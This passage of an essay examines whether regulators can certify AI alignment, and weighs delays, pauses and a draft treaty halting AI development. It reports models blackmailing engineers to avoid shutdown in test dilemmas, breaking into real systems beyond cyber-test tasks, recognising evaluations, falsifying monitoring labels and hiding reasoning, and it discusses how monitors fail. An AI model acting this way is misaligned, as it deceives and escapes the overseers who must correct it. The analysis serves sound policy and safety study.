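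Checking is more important than it looks from the table, because a test that could not be fooled would also help developers meet the standard. They could try one training method after another until a system passed. Without such a test, they cannot tell whether a method works or only appears to, so the third premise is one of the main reasons to believe the second.

The first premise, that a regulator must certify alignment, is easier to reject. A regulator could instead certify that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that the controls around it would hold even if it were misaligned. The evidence from 2026 suggests that current models are safe mainly because they are too weak.

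### Aircraft, medicines and irreversible failures

Governments already certify dangerous things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials showed that it was effective. If none of the n patients given a drug in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no cases would be less than 5%. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure therefore suggests a rate below one in 1,000.

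Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. Regulators want an aircraft's systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This works because engineers have measured how often the parts fail and know how they fit together. Nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates.

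That leaves AI regulators with something closer to a drug trial, which is informative only if its patients resemble those who will later take the drug. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that a developer can safely test a system only in situations where it could not escape control. But safety depends on how the system behaves on what Carlsmith calls "dangerous inputs", where it could escape. More safe tests cannot establish this without some further reason to think that the behaviour will carry over.

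Regulators also make mistakes when they certify aircraft and drugs, but they have been able to correct them. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Investigators had flight recorders and wreckage to examine. Governments grounded the aircraft, Boeing changed the flight-control software, and American regulators let it fly again in late 2020. A highly capable misaligned AI system might resist correction or copy itself elsewhere, in which case the first serious failure could be irreversible.

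Regulators can learn from AI failures, much as aviation authorities learned from theirs, if small failures come before large ones. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, point out that the rogue agents of 2026 attracted wide publicity while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. That pattern would break if systems became good at hiding their traces at about the same time as they became able to do serious damage.

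### METR's review of Anthropic's safety claim

No regulator has yet certified a frontier model as aligned. The closest equivalent is a voluntary exercise in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe and the research group METR reviews the argument.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests partly on the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic takes each argument alone to show only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case if they are independent, but a much weaker one if all four assume that researchers would recognise misalignment when they saw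 it.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

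METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the reasoning behind it. A regulator that recorded only the conclusion would have certified the models correctly, but could easily have then certified their successors by mistake. Limited capability protects people only until the company trains a more capable model, so a certificate that depends on it should expire then.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic rated it "low". The two reports cover different models and use different methods, but we would expect a slow rise if safety depends on limited capability and capability keeps growing.

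Some of METR's uncertainty came from the terms of the review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A regulator with legal powers could ask for more. METR did get extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems that automate research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Better access can settle that kind of question, but a regulator would still have no test for misalignment, because nobody has invented one.

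A regulator that has to decide before release also lacks evidence from public use. In its March 2026 review, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator could get some of this evidence by first approving a model for a few thousand users, but this would expose them to whatever the tests had missed.

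### How far alignment training carries over

Research on alignment training bears on the second premise, that no known method would work. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas it had set up, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests.

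| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people on dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to certify alignment. In those examples a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The training therefore differed greatly from the tests, yet it still worked, with a small fraction of the data. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.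 Improvements from training on such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards the results.

So the second premise is too strong if it means that good behaviour never carries over to new situations. But the premise is about systems far more capable than people, and Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models remains unsolved. They also say their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action.

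Their failures are at least as relevant to regulators. Training on cases that closely resembled the tests lowered the measured rate of blackmail but didn't improve results on separate audits. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A regulator that publishes a fixed test gives every company a reason to train like this. Scores would rise, but the regulator would learn less and less from them. To avoid this, the regulator would need secret tests and would have to replace them often.

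Anthropic used its better methods on every model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and serious misbehaviour continued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

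Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, so its checks had detected them, but it had not managed to remove them. A standard prohibiting them would have been at least partly checkable, and Anthropic would have failed it.

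A regulator might prescribe how companies train their models instead of testing them, but a rule about the final stage of training alone would not determine a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that models given the same final alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about desired behaviour they had learned from beforehand. Lindsey (2026), discussing Anthropic's work in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

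### What passing a test is worth

How much a certificate should reassure anyone depends on how many dangerous models the test behind it would catch. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of new models are dangerously misaligned, and that the test wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, the share of dangerous models among those that pass is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

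If it catches only 30%, the share is 0.14 / 0.90, or about 16%.

| Dangerous models caught | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, companies have trained against the test until it fails dangerous models no more often than safe ones, so the result gives the regulator no information. In the middle row, a pass barely lowers the estimated risk, but a fail triples it. A weak test like this is therefore a fairly good basis for stopping models, though a poor one for approving them. A law could let a fail block a release without letting a pass shield the company from liability.

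Even the good test falls well short of the safety standard society sets for aircraft. To reduce a 20% risk to one in a million, a test would have to miss fewer than four of every million dangerous models. Nobody could confirm that a test was that accurate, because doing so would require trying it on millions of models already known to be dangerous.

Regulators also wouldn't know which row of the table applied. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. After the British test of Mythos 5, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

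Other ways of checking also have problems. Many developers read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The obvious alternative is to examine the model's internal activity, but Anthropic's interpretability team, which does this, has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards tools that could help within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. These tools may well improve the odds in the table, but a regulator shouldn't plan on a full account of how a model works.

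Searching records after the event is difficult too. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of test logs that contained a fourth incident. Its second search covered 481 million logs, and Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. No human staff could read that many, so auditors will depend on AI systems to check AI systems. In a case study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, frontier models falsified the labels used for such monitoring.

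Researchers can measure a test's quality to some extent by training models with hidden faults and seeing what share of the faults an auditor finds. A regulator could require developers to publish that share, which would be far more useful than a statement that a model had passed. It might still overstate the test's quality, because faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves.

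### What undecidability results show

Some critics go further and say that mathematics rules out certification. They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever launch a cyberattack. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and launches an attack if and only if P stops. A perfect checker could therefore be used to tell whether any program stops, and Turing showed that nothing can do that. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) uses an argument of this kind.

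The theorem is about a checker that has to give the right answer for every possible program. A regulator doesn't need one, because it could use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and refuse any program that gets that answer. Linux already does this with small programs that users load into its core, rejecting any that it cannot show to be safe, including some harmless ones. Developers who want approval then write programs that are easy to check. In 2009 researchers completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification says. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), De Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building AI systems out of parts already proved to be aligned.

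The theorem isn't the relevant obstacle for today's models. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so one could in principle check its response to every prompt up to a given length. But with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check. More fundamentally, a proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has defined "aligned" mathematically.

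Properties narrower than alignment can have precise definitions. A developer could try to prove that the software around a model never lets it open a connection to the internet, which would have been a useful guarantee in the summer of 2026. The guarantee would hold only if the hardware and network matched the proof's assumptions, and several of that summer's incidents began with a misconfiguration. Nobody knows whether a system that is easy to check can also match the best models. If it can't, few companies will build one unless the law makes them.

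### Forcing the missing invention

Laws have sometimes required what nobody could yet do, and industry has then found a way to do it. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut emissions of two pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year, and of a third pollutant by the same amount by 1976. Carmakers said they did not have the technology, but most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases.

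Regulators and Congress postponed the full emissions limits several times, and carmakers did not meet them until the early 1980s, after Congress had relaxed one of them. Several conditions made success likely. Inventors had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s. Carmakers risked a $10,000 fine for each non-compliant car they sold. If the technology arrived late, people would breathe dirty air for a few more years, which was bad but not irreversible. When these conditions are missing, governments usually relax or drop the requirement. In 1990, California ordered large carmakers to make 2% of their 1998 sales emission-free, but it dropped that target in 1996 because the batteries weren't good enough.

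Above all, anyone could measure a car's exhaust emissions, so carmakers and the government both knew when a car met the standard. Strict rules of this kind therefore answer the second premise, that nobody can meet the standard, much better than the third, that nobody can check whether it has been met. If a law demanded aligned systems and regulators could measure only test scores, the industry would invent ways to get good scores, whether or not the systems were aligned.

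In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official tests and reduce their emissions only during them. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads. An AI regulator can similarly monitor models in everyday use, but it cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to seize control in order to see what happens.

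A legislature could instead force the invention of better measurements. For example, it might allow companies to train more capable models only once independent researchers could find most of the faults planted in existing ones. That target is demanding, but a regulator could tell whether a company had met it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that such a programme would have to begin with much more published evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that shared and enforced technical standards will probably be necessary, but that the prerequisites for discussing them don't yet exist. Companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce the evidence first and publish it so that rival companies and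 independent scientists can judge it.

### Certification on different views of the difficulty

A certificate's value depends on how dangerous someone thought the model was beforehand. The table shows this for three people with very different expectations, using the same two made-up tests as before.

| Risk before the test | After passing the 90% test | After passing the 30% test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
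| 20% | 2.6% | 16% |
| 95% | 67% | 93% |

Kapoor and Narayanan are near the optimistic end, though they don't say that everything is under control, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They think that known methods of restricting and monitoring agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that companies will do more good by spending extra money on such controls than on alignment. On their view, a certificate of alignment is mostly irrelevant, but it would be valuable to certify that a developer has isolated its test systems, monitors its agents and gives somebody the authority to stop them, much of which inspectors could check today.

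Certification of alignment itself is most useful to people who think the problem is hard but solvable with current methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes but does not endorse the view that if safety mainly requires "operational excellence" and people who care, a company like Anthropic can probably manage it. On that view, the danger would come largely from careless developers, and a certificate could hold them to what careful ones already do. Careful companies also make mistakes that a regulator can look for without a theory of alignment. The headings of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* list several, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

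Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, views most current models favourably but is seriously worried about future ones. Someone who agrees could accept a certificate for a current model and give it almost no weight as evidence about the next. The certificate would have to name the model, the tools it may use and the controls around it, and expire when any of them changed. Its main benefit might be that companies, having to justify each renewal, would have a reason to pay for the research that Hubinger thinks is missing.

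Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are among the most pessimistic about alignment. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that began working on alignment long before the large AI companies existed. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) states the institute's position that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky and Soares were still pessimistic after the events of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and get access to the internet.

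For someone who starts from a 95% risk, even the better test leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster after a pass. A certificate would do harm, because it would encourage companies and governments to go ahead. On this view, a regulator could still be useful if it could detect hidden abilities, by certifying systems that are too weak to be dangerous and refusing everything stronger. The original argument counted refusing every application as a failure of certification, but Yudkowsky and Soares would count it as a success, and would rather that governments openly stopped the development of superintelligence.

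## Whether slowing or stopping AI development avoids the problem

The main reply to people who think alignment is too hard for regulation to help is that a law could help without solving alignment, by keeping companies from building the systems that would need it. If researchers are unlikely to find a reliable method in time, a government may be able to give them more time. If no amount of time would be enough, it could ban the systems altogether.

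Calls to slow or stop AI cover three policies that make very different demands on governments.

| Policy | How it ends | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A short delay at a chosen moment | On a date set in advance | Somebody picks the right moment, and companies use the time well |
| A long pause with a condition for ending it | When somebody decides that researchers have met the condition | Rivals pause too, and there is a way to check the condition |
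| An indefinite ban | Only if governments repeal it | Governments enforce it everywhere, perhaps for decades |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit where Kokotajlo now works, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. This delay would last as long as many conditional pauses, but it has a target date.

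A pause that lasts until researchers solve alignment has the same problem as certification, which is that nobody can yet check whether they have solved it. Without a good test, a regulator may certify a dangerous system or keep a pause going too long. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely a catastrophe is and what people lose by waiting.

### What a delay has to achieve

A delay reduces the danger from misaligned AI only if three things are true.

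1. People use the time for safety work that they would not otherwise have finished.
2. That work also applies to the more capable systems that come later.
3. Rivals do not use the time to overtake the developers who waited.

The second condition favours a late pause. Researchers learn more from a system that closely resembles the dangerous one, so a year spent studying the last safe model should teach them more than a year spent studying a chatbot from 2023. But waiting may mean pausing too late. Aaron Scher and others on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that stopping becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists,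 because governments then have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one.

They are also pessimistic about the third condition. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, a national pause that lasted longer than the catch-up time would only change who builds the dangerous system.

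### What a year is worth

In April 2024, in the comments on Tabarrok's essay, Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, discussed the value of a one-year pause. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause at about the time companies reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would have roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. He thought the one-year pause would raise the chance of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10%, so a policy would have to remove nearly all the risk to gain ten points.

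Barnett then proposed that, to be worthwhile, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.7 percentage points. About 0.7% of the world's population died each year before the pandemic, and if advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a year's delay would mean that roughly that share of the people now alive would die. Kokotajlo agreed that this was the right threshold for people who mostly want to help those alive today, and thought a well-timed pause could exceed it even if alignment was much easier than he believed. Barnett also found that plausible, but doubted the explanations people had given of how a pause would help.

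If p is the chance of catastrophe without a pause, and r is the share of that risk that the pause removes, the pause clears Barnett's bar when

p × r > 0.7%.

The last column of the table assumes that a one-year pause removes a tenth of the risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk a pause must remove | Net gain if it removes a tenth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% | +7.3 |
| 10% | 7% | +0.3 |
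| 5% | 14% | −0.2 |
| 1% | 70% | −0.6 |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 80% can support a pause even if they expect it to reduce that risk very little, but someone who puts it at 1% would need the pause to remove most of the risk. Below 0.7%, no pause could be worth it by this measure.

Kokotajlo's guess about a ten-year pause can be tested the same way. The other nine years would double the benefit and cost about 6.3 more points, so they are worthwhile only if the first year gains more than 6.3. With Kokotajlo's ten points, the one-year pause has a net gain of 9.3 and the ten-year pause a net gain of 13. If the first year gains only five points, the one-year pause comes out ahead, by 4.3 to 3. (Kokotajlo called these initial guesses, "not super stable".)

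The bar is lower if AI would prevent only some deaths, and falls to 0.35 points if it would prevent half of them. The comparison also leaves out future generations, and anybody who gives them much weight will accept a pause that removes far less risk. But counting any harm the pause itself might do, such as putting a less careful country in the lead, would raise the bar.

### Amodei's waiting period

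*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecasts that AI will become able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows its development. If the forecast is right, the time Kokotajlo proposed for a one-year pause is close.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

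The sequel proposes a rule that would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their successors faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

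The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the training delay. Amodei said the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy.

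| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months before the same two milestones |
| Cap on the computing power used for capabilities research | About a year before the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

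The first three rows are medians from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The training delay achieves so little because Anthropic's research continues during it, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a similar explanation for the waiting periods. A company waiting for its new model can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figures are not an independent check on Lifland's, because Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model.

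The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their computing power for capabilities research and the rest for things like serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts at 64%. Auditors would verify the figures, which makes this rule easier to check than most. But Larsen and Dean expect that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

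The short delays can still be worthwhile. On Barnett's accounting, a delay of 126 days is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.24 points, and a delay of two or three days if it lowers the risk by about 0.005 points. Fixing 18,000 security issues could plausibly achieve that smaller reduction. Anthropic's six-week delay did almost nothing to postpone danger, but the staff did safety work in that time, which is the first condition for a useful delay.

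Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" and so greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would gain less time than that. Lifland objects that a year or two would not be enough, and that a delay of many years would require a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

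Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei's answer to the worry about China: America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That answer works for the waiting period, because a delay of about four months fits inside the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, if the lead is still that long. A one-year delay would exceed that lead unless export controls on chips or an agreement slowed China down as well.

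### When only one developer succeeds

People who expect Anthropic or another careful company to solve alignment may see little need for a long pause. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argues that they still need regulation, because one company building a safe system doesn't stop another from building an unsafe one. He sees three ways to deal with that risk.

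- The first aligned superintelligence could prevent anyone from ever building an unaligned one, for instance by disabling the necessary chips all over the world. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act".
- Governments could deny advanced AI to everyone who might build it unsafely.
- Aligned systems could reliably defend people against unaligned ones.

No leading company says it plans a pivotal act, and Barten doubts that defence would win, which leaves regulation. Barten adds that a government able to keep advanced AI from almost everyone could also keep it from the leading companies, and would then not need to solve alignment.

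The conclusion depends on the third option. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may have a lasting advantage with some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, and that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ready first. Nobody has the evidence to settle this. But anyone who is unsure whether defence would work has a reason to want regulation, even if they are confident in one company's alignment research.

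Going from regulating almost everyone to regulating everyone is harder than Barten suggests. Leading companies support a rule that stops only those lagging behind them, but a government that also stops the leaders has to overcome their opposition and give up the benefits that would have made the rule popular.

### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Training an AI to behave usefully can give it goals that nobody intended, much as evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food and people then invented calorie-free sweeteners. A system far more intelligent than people would pursue its goals using resources that people need to live, and it would win any conflict over those resources. Developers could not learn from the failure because nobody would survive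 it.

If this is right, it doesn't matter which company or country builds the system first. A short delay helps only if it leads to a longer one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide halt. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Scher and colleagues share this view of alignment but argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, since governments routinely act on risks hundreds of times less likely. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. By Barnett's measure, which counts only people alive today, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 14 percentage points to be worth it. Even a halt that removed the whole risk would therefore not be worth it to somebody who uses this measure and puts the risk at 10%, though it clearly would be to somebody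 who puts it at 80%. Somebody at 10% can still support the halt, but only if they care about future generations or expect AI to save far fewer lives than Barnett assumes.

### How the draft treaty would work

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would begin with the United States and China, which would form its Executive Council, and then add as many other countries as possible. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

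| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

California's SB 53 requires paperwork from developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that threshold. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

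Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce the limits. Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but moving any would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. Intelligence agencies could find the largest data centres by their size and electricity use, while police and tax authorities would look for small ones in sales records. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They are uncertain about clusters of 1,000.

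They chose 16 chips because so few would take a long time to break the limit. Sixteen H100s used efficiently perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so reaching the ban would take

10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

or about two years.

The limits would not stay effective for long if researchers kept finding better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that such methods improve training efficiency roughly threefold each year. At that pace, a legal run of 10^24 operations could after four years match one that takes 8 × 10^25 today. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances general AI, a restriction that Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea". Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because about 5,000 people do technical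 work at the top AI companies.

A country that suspects a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. If governments confirmed a violation, they would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Keeping chips at known sites also makes them easier to disable.

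One weakness of the inspection rules is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own facilities. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to make up for this, as in past nuclear treaties. The two rivals may accept nothing stronger, but this leaves the treaty dependent on spying in the two countries where a secret project would be most dangerous.

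Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with confidence-building measures. In September 2026, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A treaty that could halt research everywhere would also need a powerful enforcement body, which would itself be a danger.

### Research that moves abroad

The third story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* begins with a hit film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth. Frightened voters get the United States to shut down its AI companies and ban connecting more than a handful of H100 chips. Researchers move to India and Australia, which the United States cannot risk pressuring because it needs them against China. Within one to four years the world is back where it was before the ban, except that research is more spread out and in countries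 that care less about safety. Nearly all the safety research done in the meantime turns out to be useless because American researchers could study only weak systems.

In this story, the second and third conditions for a useful delay fail. Scher and colleagues would not dispute most of it. They estimate that a pause only in the US would gain about six months, which is more pessimistic than the story's estimate. They see this as the reason for a treaty, since researchers who move to another member country would face the same limits there.

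How well a treaty to halt AI development works depends on whether countries outside it can get chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them, so a coalition that included the main producers could restrict the supply to non-members. The objection that other countries would carry on is therefore weaker against such a treaty than against a national ban. But better methods would reduce the number of chips a defector needs, so the longer a ban lasted, the more it would rely on limits on research, which are the hardest part to enforce.

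### Whether a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause could make alignment harder even if few researchers moved abroad. Alignment researchers make progress by testing ideas on real models and seeing what fails. During a pause they would be limited to old models, and Belrose thought alignment research had gone badly before there were capable models to study. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies could use all the improvements at once when it ended, so capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. Society would then have less time to notice and correct mistakes than if nobody had paused.

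The point about feedback has good evidence behind it, since Anthropic found the weaknesses in its alignment training largely by studying models it had already built. But the objection has become weaker since 2023, because if development paused today, researchers would have much more capable models to study than they had then. Much work on those models also remains unfinished, including removing the motivated reasoning that Anthropic has detected.

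Governments could prevent a sudden jump by ending the pause gradually. Suppose chips became 30 times as powerful during a pause. If a treaty body then doubled the limit on training every six months, developers would need about two and a half years to take full advantage of the better chips. Enforcement would have to continue after the pause, when companies and governments would be most impatient. If the pause collapsed instead, it would cause the jump that Belrose feared. The draft treaty carries this risk because it lets people keep their chips and allows monitored factories to make more, so a country that withdrew could scale up training quickly.

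### Defining what the law forbids

The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, and a definition that can be applied only after a system exists cannot help prevent it from being built. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the number of computing operations used in training instead.

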